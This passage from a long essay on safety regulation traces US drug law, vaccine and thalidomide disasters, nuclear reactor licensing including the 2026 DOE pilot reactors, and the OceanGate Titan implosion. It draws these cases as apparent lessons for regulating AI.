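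A medical society in Washington proposed the Act, and Congress passed it with almost no debate, within a decade of the first commercial antitoxins. This timing fits poorly with the common account in which approval comes last. Ordinary drugs had no comparable control for another 36 years.

### From honest labels to proof of safety

Most medicines on sale in 1900 were private mixtures whose makers did not have to reveal their ingredients. Food makers could also add preservatives without testing them. From 1902 Harvey Wiley, the Department of Agriculture's chief chemist, fed substances such as borax and formaldehyde to volunteers from the department's staff, whom newspapers called the "poison squad". Some became ill, though none is known to have died from it. In the essay *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky, a physician at an advocacy group, credits these experiments and Wiley's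 speeches to women's clubs with building support for a federal law.

Wiley wanted makers to prove that their products were safe, but the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 did not require them to test anything. The Act prohibited adulterated goods and false labels, and made drug makers state on the label how much alcohol, opium, cocaine or certain other substances a medicine contained. Wiley's bureau could act only after a product was on sale, and the penalties were small. In 1916 it analysed Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment and found mostly mineral oil. Stanley paid a fine of $20.

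Accurate labels did little to protect patients when the maker had not checked whether an ingredient was dangerous. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an effective new drug against bacterial infections. Its chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a sweet liquid related to antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but never tested it on animals. The product, sold as Elixir Sulfanilamide, destroyed patients' kidneys and killed more than 100 people, many of them children.

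Selling it was legal. The FDA, which had taken over Wiley's work, could seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not. If Massengill had called it a solution, the agency would have had no grounds to act. Inspectors spent weeks tracing bottles through pharmacies and doctors' records. Pharma's Almanac's *The End of an Era* traces compulsory animal testing of drugs to these deaths.

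The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required the maker of a new drug to send the FDA evidence that it was safe. The drug could go on sale 60 days later unless the agency objected, and the agency could extend the wait to 180 days. This was weaker than requiring approval, because an overworked or inattentive reviewer could let a drug through by doing nothing. Still, for the first time, someone outside the company saw the test results in time to stop the sale.

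### A licensed vaccine that caused polio

Vaccines already faced stricter rules. Since 1944 the government had licensed each biological product as well as its factory. On 12 April 1955, researchers announced that Jonas Salk's polio vaccine had worked in a trial involving about 1.8 million children, and officials licensed it the same day.

Manufacturers made Salk's vaccine by killing poliovirus with formaldehyde. For the trial, the manufacturers, Salk's laboratory and the government had all checked each batch for live virus. Once the vaccine was on sale, the government mostly relied on the manufacturers' own tests and reviewed their paperwork. Cutter Laboratories, a family firm in California, had thrown away batches in which it found live virus, but the rules did not require it to report them. It then sold batches that had passed its tests but still contained live virus. The live virus paralysed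 about 200 people and killed ten. Many of the victims had never had the vaccine and caught polio from a vaccinated child.

Cutter's tests failed partly because the company examined too little vaccine. Suppose one dose in 1,000 contains live virus. A laboratory that tests 300 doses has about a 74% chance (0.999^300) of finding no live virus, even though a batch of 100,000 would include about 100 contaminated doses. Salk had also taken his own vaccine, but his good health was no evidence that the doses a factory made two years later would be safe. Aviation regulators deal with this problem by certifying production separately from the design.

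The government stopped the programme, inspected every manufacturer and let vaccination resume under new regulations. Manufacturers had to filter out clumps of material that could shield the virus from formaldehyde, test larger samples, and show that they could make consecutive batches without live virus, since one good batch proved little if the maker had discarded the bad ones before and after it. In 1958 a California jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to compensate two children because it had sold a product unfit for use. Even strict liability does little to prevent harm when a firm trusts its own tests, as the Boeing case later showed.

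### Thalidomide

A German company began selling thalidomide in 1957 as a sleeping pill, and doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The company had not properly tested whether it could harm a fetus. The usual estimate is that thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children by the time the company withdrew it in late 1961. Many of them were born without arms or legs. An unknown number of other pregnancies ended in miscarriage or stillbirth.

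In September 1960 the Richardson-Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, thought the safety evidence was poor, and she later noticed reports that long-term users had suffered nerve damage. The 60-day limit gave her little time, but she didn't have to prove that the drug was dangerous. Each time the deadline approached, she declared the application incomplete and asked for more data, which restarted the review period. The company's representatives contacted her dozens of times and complained to her superiors. She was still asking questions when news of the birth defects arrived.

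The 1938 Act still allowed a company to send unapproved drugs to doctors for "investigational" use without telling the FDA. Richardson-Merrell had sent more than two million thalidomide tablets to over 1,000 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental, and few doctors kept useful records. Seventeen American children are known to have been born with defects caused by thalidomide.

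Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962. Companies now had to wait for the FDA to approve a drug before selling it, whereas previously they could sell it if the agency did not object in time. Companies also had to notify the FDA before testing a drug on people, and researchers had to obtain the subjects' consent, with some exceptions. The amendments also required companies to report harmful effects after approval and to follow good manufacturing practice.

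The most far-reaching duty was to show by "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that a drug worked. Like much of the law, this requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's years of investigating high drug prices and useless products, not from thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The bill had been about to fail when the thalidomide scandal led Congress to pass it.

### What trials can and cannot exclude

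A company now begins with laboratory and animal studies, then sends the FDA a plan for human trials. The trials may start after 30 days unless the agency objects, so the 1938 method still applies at this earlier stage. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who studies the FDA, explains the three phases of trials in the podcast *AI Testing and Evaluation* (Sullivan, Carpenter and colleagues). In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to healthy people and look for toxic effects. In Phase 2, they give it to patients with the disease, often comparing them with patients who do not receive it. Phase 3 consists of large randomized trials. Because chance decides who gets the new drug, the groups should be alike in other respects, and a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the drug.

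Phase 1 volunteers now take the risk that Lazear and the Medicinalco chemists once took. In London in 2006, six healthy men were injected with a new antibody about ten minutes apart. The dose was 500 times smaller than one that animals had tolerated. All six men suffered organ failure but survived. If the researchers had waited a day after the first injection, they would have harmed only one man, and regulators now expect researchers to wait.

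Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a drug harms each patient with probability *p*, the chance that *n* patients all escape is:

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

Statisticians set this probability equal to 0.05 to find the largest risk that remains plausible when nobody is harmed. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small risks, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. The same rule explains why test flights cannot prove an airliner safe. The table applies the rule to the usual size of each trial phase.

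| Stage | People who take the drug | Highest risk not excluded if nobody is harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-experiment | 1 | 95% |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | 14% to 3% |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1% to 0.1% |
| Needed to exclude a harm of 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 0.01% |

A harm that strikes one patient in 10,000 would affect a thousand people if ten million took the drug. Researchers would have to test the drug on about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and very few companies test that many before selling a drug. That figure also assumes that researchers would recognize the harm when they saw it. This is harder with heart attacks, because people also have them without taking the drug. If a drug raised the yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.1%, a trial would need about 160,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

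RotaShield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, was approved in 1998. In earlier trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants developed a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a dummy vaccine. Chance could easily explain that difference. After doctors began using the vaccine widely, they reported more cases to a national monitoring system, and the maker withdrew it in 1999. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. The makers of two replacement vaccines each tested their own vaccine on more than 60,000 infants.

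The company behind thalidomide had given the drug to many people but had not studied its effects in early pregnancy, so testing more of the same kinds of patients would not have exposed the danger. Among women who took it during a few sensitive weeks of early pregnancy, the risk to the baby was probably 20% or more. Following even 30 such pregnancies would almost certainly have revealed the harm.

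As with pacemakers, the company runs the trials and the FDA judges them, although Carpenter says some people think the agency runs them itself. The FDA also comments on the trial design and inspects the sites. Like Boeing's regulators, its reviewers depend on information from a firm that wants approval. But in a blinded trial, neither the doctors nor the patients know who is taking the drug, and a company that has stated in advance what it will measure cannot easily switch to a more favorable measure later. These safeguards limit how much a biased tester can influence the results, and they don't require the regulator to repeat the trial.

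### Delay and trust

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done more harm than good. Companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the United States between 1951 and 1962, but only about 16 a year in the rest of the 1960s. He found little sign that the drugs kept off the market would have been unusually bad. Other critics pointed to medicines that British patients could get years before Americans, and called the delay the "drug lag".

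The FDA has a reason to be too cautious. If it approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and their families may testify before Congress. Patients who die while a good drug is under review usually never learn that it could have saved them. Javorsky, who favours strong regulation, agrees that officials avoid risk for this reason, and she adds that the cost of the process pushes small companies to turn to large ones. She also notes that the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010.

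Regulation cannot explain all of the decline, which began before 1962. Research also became less productive in Britain, though the fall was smaller there. Companies may already have found many of the easier drugs. Peltzman's count also treats every new drug that failed to appear as a loss, which assumes that patients and doctors could tell which drugs worked.

Carpenter doubts that they could. A patient who recovers after taking a pill does not know whether the pill caused the recovery, and a doctor who sees a few dozen such patients knows little more. Randomized trials can settle the question, but they are expensive, and a company whose rivals sell untested drugs has little reason to pay for one. Carpenter told Sullivan and colleagues that without the FDA's veto, medicines would still be sold, but people would know far less about them and trust them less. Benamouzig and Carpenter, in *Learning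 from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, define the system as a minimum set of experiments combined with a possible veto by the state. On this view, regulation produces the trials, and the trials give the drugs some of their value.

Two pieces of evidence favour Carpenter. After 1962 the FDA had outside experts review about 3,400 products that it had let onto the market under the 1938 Act, which required makers to show only that their products were safe. It eventually judged about 1,050 of them ineffective, although doctors had been prescribing many of these for years without discovering that they didn't work. The rise in diphtheria deaths in Chicago after 1901, when parents refused an antitoxin that was generally a good medicine, shows that distrust can lead to deaths.

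Neither example shows that the current amount of testing is right. A country could require proof that drugs work and still demand trials that are too large or review them too slowly. Carpenter himself grants that some useful drugs arrive late, or never, because testing them would cost more than they could earn.

Congress tried to shorten the wait for approval in 1992 by letting the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Reviews became much faster, but the agency now collects fees from, and negotiates with, the companies whose products it judges. Underwriters Laboratories similarly came to depend on manufacturers' fees. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), written in response to proposals for a similar agency for AI, describes the FDA's relationship with these companies as a serious weakness.

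The FDA also approves some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that is expected to predict the real benefit. For example, it may accept evidence that a drug shrinks tumours instead of evidence that patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit while patients are taking the drug. AI Now Institute finds that the agency's power drops sharply once a product is on sale. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, is an example. The FDA approved it on a surrogate endpoint in 2011. A larger trial, reported in 2019, found that it did not work, but the manufacturer contested the finding, and the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

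## Nuclear reactors: the state as developer and regulator

The US government built the first nuclear reactors itself, so for more than a decade the organization that developed the technology also decided whether it was safe. A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a uranium atom, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split further atoms. The reactor is "critical" when each split leads on average to exactly one more, which keeps the power steady. Fewer than one in a hundred of the neutrons emerge late, some of them many seconds after the split. As long as the chain reaction depends on these late neutrons, the power changes slowly enough for people to control it. If the reaction can grow without them, the power can multiply thousands of times in a fraction of a second.

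### Chicago, BORAX-I and SL-1

In late 1942 the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team stacked graphite and uranium into a pile under the stands of a University of Chicago football field. Their director, Arthur Compton, had meant to build it in a forest outside the city, but a labour dispute delayed construction there. He approved the city site without asking the university's president, because he thought the president would have had to refuse.

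On 2 December Fermi had a colleague pull out the last neutron-absorbing control rod a little at a time. At each step he calculated how far the neutron count should rise and checked his figure against the instruments. One man stood ready with an axe to cut the rope that held up an emergency rod, and three others waited above the pile with a neutron-absorbing liquid. The pile became critical that afternoon and ran at about half a watt, too little power to produce much radioactive material that could escape. Fermi was about as careful as a self-tester can be. The few dozen people in the room understood the experiment, but a handful of people had also accepted its risk on behalf of more than three million Chicagoans, who knew nothing about it because the project was a wartime secret.

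Later teams did their most dangerous work in the Idaho desert. Engineers from Argonne National Laboratory built BORAX-I there, a small water-cooled reactor, to find out what happened when the power surged. They pulled a control rod out quickly dozens of times, and each time the water boiled and the steam stopped the chain reaction. On 22 July 1954, operating the reactor from a trailer half a mile away, they withdrew the rod far enough and fast enough to destroy it. The engineers who built the reactor had predicted that it would release about 80 megajoules, but it exploded and released 135.

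Argonne also designed SL-1, a prototype power plant for remote Army radar stations, built at the same desert site. On the night of 3 January 1961, three military operators were reconnecting its control rods after a shutdown. The job required one of them to lift the central rod about 4 inches by hand, but he lifted it about 20. Within milliseconds, the power surged to thousands of times its normal level. The water slammed into the lid and threw the whole vessel upwards, and all three men died.

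Nobody knows why the operator lifted the rod so far, though the rods had often stuck and he may have been pulling hard to free it. Other operators said afterwards that the crews knew the rod could set off the reactor. The crews had no say in a design that let one hand movement do this. The managers knew that rods were sticking and that strips of neutron-absorbing boron were coming loose, but they kept the reactor running. BORAX-I had demonstrated this kind of accident more than six years earlier. Designers have since had to make sure that a reactor stays shut down even with its most powerful rod fully out.

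### From distance to containment

In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the wartime programme, set up an advisory Reactor Safeguard Committee under the physicist Edward Teller. According to Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom*, Teller thought that industry's usual trial and error was intolerable when one error could endanger a city, so designs had to be tested on paper. The committee asked designers to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. Its members then tried to think of a worse one, and if they succeeded, they sent the analysis back. Teller's friends called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention". Its first engineer objected that safeguards should rest on experience, and resigned after one meeting. His objection was reasonable, but there was hardly any experience to use.

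By 1948 the committee had a rule of thumb for the empty land around a reactor:

*R = 0.01 √P*

Here *R* is the radius in miles and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The rule assumed that half of the radioactive fission products would escape in a cloud, and that a person at the boundary would receive 300 roentgens, a dose that can kill.

| Reactor | Heat output | Radius | Area inside |
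|---|---|---|---|
| SL-1 | 3 megawatts | 0.55 miles | 0.9 square miles |
| Small test reactor | 10 megawatts | 1 mile | 3.1 square miles |
| Large power station (about 1,000 megawatts of electricity) | 3,000 megawatts | 17.3 miles | 942 square miles |

The rule required an empty circle around each reactor, with an area proportional to the reactor's power. A small reactor in the desert could easily meet it. A large commercial plant would have needed a circle about four times the size of Chicago, and utilities wanted their plants near customers because long power lines were expensive.

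Engineers found an alternative to remote siting when General Electric had to build a submarine reactor at West Milton, within 30 miles of Albany, New York. They enclosed the reactor in a large steel shell designed to hold in the radioactive cloud from an accident. Almost every American power reactor designed afterwards had a containment building.

In 1960 the AEC's staff and its advisers agreed on how to calculate the benefit of a containment building. They assumed that a large pipe would break, the cooling water would escape and the fuel would melt. Half of the radioactive iodine would reach the air inside the building, which would leak 0.1% of its contents a day. In the first two hours, about 0.004% of the iodine would get out (half of one-twelfth of 0.1%). The old rule had assumed that half of the iodine would escape at once, which is 12,000 times as much. Under the new assumptions, a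 reactor needed far less land around it.

The calculation assumed that the containment building would hold, whereas distance protects people even if every machine fails. The AEC's advisers worried that precise figures would give the public a false sense of certainty. Utilities disliked fixed distances for other reasons, and their objections had already led the AEC to withdraw a proposed rule in 1959. The version it adopted in 1962 was a guide. Under its text, which the NRC has kept on file, how far engineering could replace distance was to be settled by later operating experience.

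Until then the AEC judged each site separately, sometimes generously. In 1958 a company proposed a reactor near the small town of Elk River, Minnesota. The company estimated that a bad accident could expose someone at the site boundary to a thyroid dose of 4,800 rem in eight hours. The advisers thought this dose much too high as a standard and disliked the location, but they accepted the site with conditions on land and on how tightly the containment was sealed. The later guide used a limit of 300 rem over two hours.

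### The promoter issues the licences

Until 1954 only the government could own a reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of that year allowed private companies to build them, and required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage the industry and to protect the public from its hazards. Members of Congress had considered creating separate agencies for these two jobs, but there were too few experts to staff both. In 1955 AEC Commissioner Willard Libby feared that "unnecessary regulation" would end the technology before it could develop.

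*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes the two steps of licensing. A company first applied for a construction permit, which required only "reasonable assurance" that it could run the plant safely. It could leave some safety questions open until it applied for an operating licence. This let the industry learn while it built, but a regulator finds it harder to refuse a licence for a finished plant.

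The first serious dispute came in 1956, when a group of utilities applied to build an advanced "breeder" reactor on Lake Erie, within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's safety advisers reported that they had too little information to say the reactor could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still pending, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking. The AEC refused to show the report to the governor of Michigan, then granted the permit by a vote of three to one.

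Unions sued to block the permit, but the Supreme Court upheld it in 1961. Two justices dissented, partly because they thought that spending millions of dollars on construction would make it harder to refuse the company an operating licence. The company got its licence. In 1966 a piece of metal that the builders had added as a safety measure came loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Some of the fuel melted, but little radioactivity escaped.

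Congress had already responded to the secrecy with a 1957 law that made the advisory committee permanent, required it to publish its reports, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because the same bill included something it badly wanted.

### A $7 billion accident and a $560 million limit

That bill dealt with insurance. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, more than they offered any other American industry but too little to pay for a disaster. General Electric told Congress that without government help it would stop building the Dresden plant near Chicago.

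Congress wanted to know how bad a reactor accident could be, so the AEC had Brookhaven National Laboratory study the question. The report, WASH-740, published in March 1957, described a hypothetical reactor that had run for 180 days about 30 miles from a large city. In the worst case, half of the reactor's fission products escaped. Depending on the weather, this release could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause about $7 billion of damage.

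The report also included experts' estimates of how likely such a release was. Some experts refused to guess, and the others gave figures from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion per reactor per year. At the highest estimate, 100 reactors would have an average of one such accident every 1,000 years. If each accident killed 3,000 people, the average would be three deaths a year, or about one chance in 50 million for each American, compared with about one in 5,000 for dying in a car accident. The report warned, however, that the experts' numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

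Insurers, who had their own money at stake, were less confident than the experts and were not willing to rely on odds of one in 100,000. They quoted about $250,000 a year for Dresden. If that bought the full $60 million of cover, they would break even with a total loss every 240 years. The comparison is rough because the premium also had to cover smaller accidents, and the insurers promised to return much of it after ten years if claims stayed low.

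The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover to the $60 million available from private insurers and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid an open-ended commitment to the industry. The cap was 8% of the worst damage estimated in WASH-740. Taxpayers carried most of the insured risk, and victims carried any losses above the cap unless Congress voted more money. In Shavell's terms, the law made every reactor owner judgment-proof above the cap. Representative Chet Holifield, the only member of the joint atomic energy committee to dissent, called this a large subsidy.

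Victims did gain some protection, since a bankrupt utility might have paid them far less than $560 million. Congress later shifted more of the cost back to the industry. Since 1975, all reactor operators have had to contribute if any reactor has a serious accident, and the pool now exceeds $16 billion. Liability is still capped, and in 2024 Congress extended the system to 2065.

### The cooling hearings and the end of the AEC

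In the mid-1960s utilities began ordering much larger reactors, and AEC experts realized that a melted core might break through the containment. Safety now depended on emergency pumps that would flood the core before it melted. In tests on a small model in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without cooling the core.

The AEC issued interim rules for emergency core cooling systems in June 1971. After local groups challenged individual plants, it opened a national hearing in January 1972. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, questioned witnesses for months. Engineers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the calculations behind the rules. It also emerged that the AEC had discouraged staff from airing such doubts, and that its reactor development division, which controlled the research money, had favoured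 the breeder over safety work on ordinary reactors. At the end of 1973 the AEC tightened the rules, among other changes lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

Larger tests in Idaho, beginning in 1978, showed that emergency cooling worked better than calculations had predicted. The AEC's engineering judgement was therefore better than its critics had feared, but nobody outside the agency could have known this in 1972, when the AEC was both promoting reactors and vouching for their emergency cooling.

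The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC. Its licensing staff became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in January 1975, and its research and promotion went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy two years later. The hearings were one reason for the change, but the government also wanted a single agency for energy research after the oil embargo of 1973.

### The industry inspects itself

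Separating the two jobs did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. A valve stuck open and drained cooling water, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency pumps. About half of the core melted, but the containment held and little radiation escaped. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant, where operators made a similar mistake but caught it in time. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC had made sure that the Three Mile Island crew learned from the Ohio incident.

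Utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years, using teams that include staff from other companies' plants. The teams watch people work, grade the plant, and report to the utility's chief executive. INPO has no legal power, but the industry's insurer takes its grades into account. Its members also have a selfish reason to be strict with one another, because another meltdown could turn the public against every plant, and each operator would have to help pay for the damage.

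Every American nuclear utility belongs to INPO, whereas most competitors of the Manchester boiler owners never joined their similar effort. INPO's weakness is that it keeps its grades confidential, which it does so that staff will speak openly. It criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and a harsh letter from INPO's president then helped force out the utility's leaders.

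### Test reactors return to the Energy Department

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to approve at least three test reactors outside its national laboratories, with the goal of making all three critical by 4 July 2026. In August the department chose 11 projects from 10 companies, which pay their own costs and need no NRC licence for the test. Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026) lists the steps: a partnership agreement, a safety design agreement, a preliminary and a final safety analysis, and a readiness review. By late November, seven new designs had become critical, five of them under the department's pilot programmes.

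| Reactor | Developer | Place | First critical in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZiaCore | Los Alamos National Laboratory | Nevada | April–May |
| Mark-0 | Antares | Idaho | 4 June |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | Utah | 18 June |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | Idaho | 30 June |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | Idaho | 4 July |
| Groves-1 | Oklo | Texas | 5 August |
| eVinci (one-fifth scale) | Westinghouse | Nevada | 24 August |

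Supporters argue that the industry had forgotten how to build prototypes. According to Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors*, companies used to go almost straight from paper designs to a full-scale plant, so every unsolved problem appeared when it was most expensive to fix. The article also reports critics' objections that the reactors are tiny, produce no electricity for the grid, and serve mainly as publicity. It concedes that the Fourth of July deadline was partly for effect.

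The critics are right that the tests have measured little so far. The Department of Energy (2026) described Valar's test as a "zero-power" demonstration, so it tested much the same thing as Fermi's pile. Such a test checks the physics of the core but not whether the cooling can remove the heat produced at full power, or the heat that used fuel keeps giving off after a shutdown, which melted the core at Three Mile Island. The department's claim, quoted in Rigzone's *Antares Successfully Tests Nuclear Microreactor*, that the Mark-0 test "confirms that the reactor can operate safely" is therefore too strong. Running at very low power protects the neighbours, because few fission products build up, but it protects the operators less, because a reactor can explode even from shutdown, as SL-1 did.

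Like the AEC, the department is also promoting the reactors it authorizes, but it had a presidential deadline as well. The NRC remains a check because a company still needs its licence to run a commercial reactor, but the pilot results may now count towards that licence. Patel (2026), in *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, reports that since 22 October applicants can rely on analyses and test data from reactors authorized by the energy and defence departments. This is sensible if the NRC examines the data as sceptically as it would a company's own, but treating another department's approval as proof would be risky.

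The next tests will put more people at greater risk. In late October the department approved the safety analysis for Radiant's 1-megawatt Kaleidos, the first in the programme to cover full power. Radiant plans to run the reactor in Idaho for the equivalent of 60 days at full power. Last Energy is waiting for permission to start a pilot reactor on a Texas A&M University campus, with the full-size core of its 20-megawatt commercial design.

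## Submersibles, private spacecraft and driverless cars: testing left to the developer

Some companies still carry people in new kinds of vehicle that nobody outside the company has approved. OceanGate, an American firm, chose not to have its submersible Titan certified and ran it where no government inspected it. US law bars regulators from setting most rules to protect people aboard private spacecraft. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which include no test of how well a computer drives.

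### Why OceanGate refused classification

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register and the American Bureau of Shipping, are private bodies that certify vessels. They check the drawings and calculations, send surveyors to watch the construction, witness tests and inspect the vessel periodically afterwards. For a submersible, the most important test puts the hull under more pressure than it will meet in service, with nobody inside. In an interview for ON&T's *Take 5*, William Kohnen, a submersible specialist, said that ten submersibles had been able to reach the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down, and that only Titan was not certified by a classification society.

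In *Why Isn't Titan Classed?* (2019), OceanGate complained that classification societies often took years to approve a new design because no standards for it existed, and argued that innovation by definition falls outside an accepted system. The company also claimed that operators' mistakes cause most accidents and that classification does little to prevent them.

The delay was a burden for a small company. But a classification society has no standard for a new material because nobody knows well enough how it fails, which is a reason to test it more. OceanGate was probably right about operators, as the French Academy's commission had been about boiler attendants in 1823, but that did not show that its hull was sound.

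### The warnings of 2018

Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder about 8 feet long with titanium ends glued on. Deep submersibles usually have a steel or titanium sphere, the best shape for spreading pressure evenly, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Submersible Implosion and Loss of Life* (2026).

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) records that on 18 January 2018 OceanGate's director of marine operations, David Lochridge, listed 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he argued for more tests of the hull, and on 23 January Stockton Rush, the company's chief executive, fired him. Lochridge had also urged OceanGate to have the American Bureau of Shipping inspect the vessel, according to Outside magazine.

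Lochridge complained to OSHA, the federal workplace regulator, that OceanGate had punished him for raising safety concerns, and the company sued him. An OSHA official emailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the email never reached the intended officer. OSHA had a backlog and never started its investigation, and Lochridge withdrew the complaint that December. The Coast Guard's board concluded that earlier government action might have made OceanGate comply with the rules or give up its *Titanic* plans.

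Kohnen also drafted a letter to Rush in March 2018, which more than 20 specialists signed. They warned that OceanGate's "experimental" approach could end in catastrophe. In a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, they also called it "at minimum, misleading to the public" for the company to claim that Titan would meet a classification society's standards when it did not intend to have the society check. The Marine Technology Society, to which Kohnen's committee belonged, would not officially send the letter, but Rush received a draft and telephoned Kohnen about it.

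### A cracked hull and its replacement

OceanGate tested Titan in June 2018 by lowering the empty submersible to 4,000 metres on a line. In December Rush took it down alone to 3,939 metres, and the company announced that the dive "completely" validated its engineering. In April 2019 he dived again with three other people. One of them, who owned a submersible himself, heard noises like gunshots and warned Rush by email that part of the hull might be breaking down.

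OceanGate's director of engineering then refused to approve dives to the *Titanic*. Six weeks after the April dive, a pilot shone a torch behind the hull's lining and found a crack about 4 feet long, running a third of the way around the hull. Rush wanted to grind it out and dive again within three weeks, but the engineering director opposed him and the company retired the hull. OceanGate did not tell customers or any authority about the crack. Rush publicly blamed the expedition's postponement on trouble with the support ship.

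The company built a second hull and began taking customers to the wreck in 2021. Rush relied on a monitoring system to warn him if the hull was about to fail. Eight acoustic sensors picked up sudden noises in the carbon fibre, and strain gauges measured how far the hull deformed. A display typically turned yellow after 30 loud noises and red after 50. Engineers wanted an audible alarm too, but Rush refused. Employees said that a yellow warning meant the pilot had to end the dive, but investigators found no written rule requiring this and no dive that had ended because of a yellow warning.

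An outside consultant told OceanGate in 2018 that the system should detect an approaching failure in time. An engineer from the University of Washington testified that it was useful only between dives, for deciding whether the hull was still fit to use. The Canadian investigators found that OceanGate had never shown by testing that the system would reliably give enough warning.

The system did record a warning that OceanGate could have found between dives. The strain readings shifted after Titan's 80th dive, in July 2022, but OceanGate plotted strain against time, which hid the change. A plot against depth would have shown that the hull now deformed differently under the same pressure. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, concluded that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately, Good Morning America reported. Instead,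 OceanGate kept diving that summer and then stored Titan outdoors for most of a Newfoundland winter. By 2023, the company no longer had a director of engineering who could refuse to approve a dive.

On 18 June 2023 Titan imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, where the pressure was roughly 4,930 pounds per square inch. Rush died with his four passengers: the *Titanic* expert Paul-Henri Nargeolet, the explorer Hamish Harding, and the businessman Shahzada Dawood and his 19-year-old son Suleman. The Coast Guard's board thought the failure began near the front, in either the carbon fibre or the glued joint. It did not blame the acrylic window, although the window was rated to only 650 metres and Titan had taken it to about 3,800, according to The Jerusalem Post.

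The Canadian laboratory found that the cylinder had probably accumulated damage on every dive, which would have brought it closer to failure even when the dive succeeded. Successful dives were therefore misleading evidence of its safety. Even for a hull that never weakens, ten safe dives rule out only a risk of failure above about one in four per dive.

Rush shared every danger with his passengers on the last dive, and had more to lose than any insurer or shareholder. Sharing the danger did not make him safer, because he misjudged it and removed people who might have corrected him. His presence may have made the passengers less safe, since a chief executive riding in his own submersible looks like good evidence that it works. The board also found that he had exaggerated Titan's safety margins and the number of test dives its hull had made. If he had survived, the board would have recommended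 that the Coast Guard refer him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution.

### How Titan escaped inspection

US law requires a commercial submersible to have a Coast Guard certificate if it carries even one paying passenger. OceanGate called its customers "mission specialists", never registered Titan in any country, and dived in international waters from a Canadian ship. Canada's transport department knew that Titan was operating out of St. John's but didn't know it was unregistered, and never inspected it.

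The American rules also gave a company that wanted to comply few ways to do so. The Coast Guard inspects passenger submersibles only for dives to 150 feet, and the *Titanic* lies about 80 times deeper. Industry leaders told the board that this limit discouraged new ventures and might tempt operators to ignore the rules. The board recommended that the Coast Guard review the limits with the industry and set out how to certify a novel design.

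The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, published guidelines for passenger submersibles in 2001, but they bind only countries that put them into domestic law, so a company like OceanGate could still look for a port where they don't apply. The Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Japan require classification. The NTSB has asked the Coast Guard to propose making the guidelines mandatory worldwide, gCaptain reported. In June 2026, three years after the implosion, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada recommended the same, and asked Canada to apply the guidelines to every crewed submersible in its waters or working with a Canadian ship. Canada had issued a bulletin on submersibles that April, but the board noted that bulletins are not enforceable.

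### Private spacecraft: a limit for the public and a form for the passengers

US law explicitly allows companies to carry people in uncertified spacecraft. The FAA licenses commercial launches, but its licence mainly protects people outside the vehicle. An applicant must show that the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the public is no more than 0.0001 per launch. Two hundred launches a year, all exactly at this limit, would cause an average of one such casualty every 50 years. The risk to any one member of the public may not exceed one in a million per launch.

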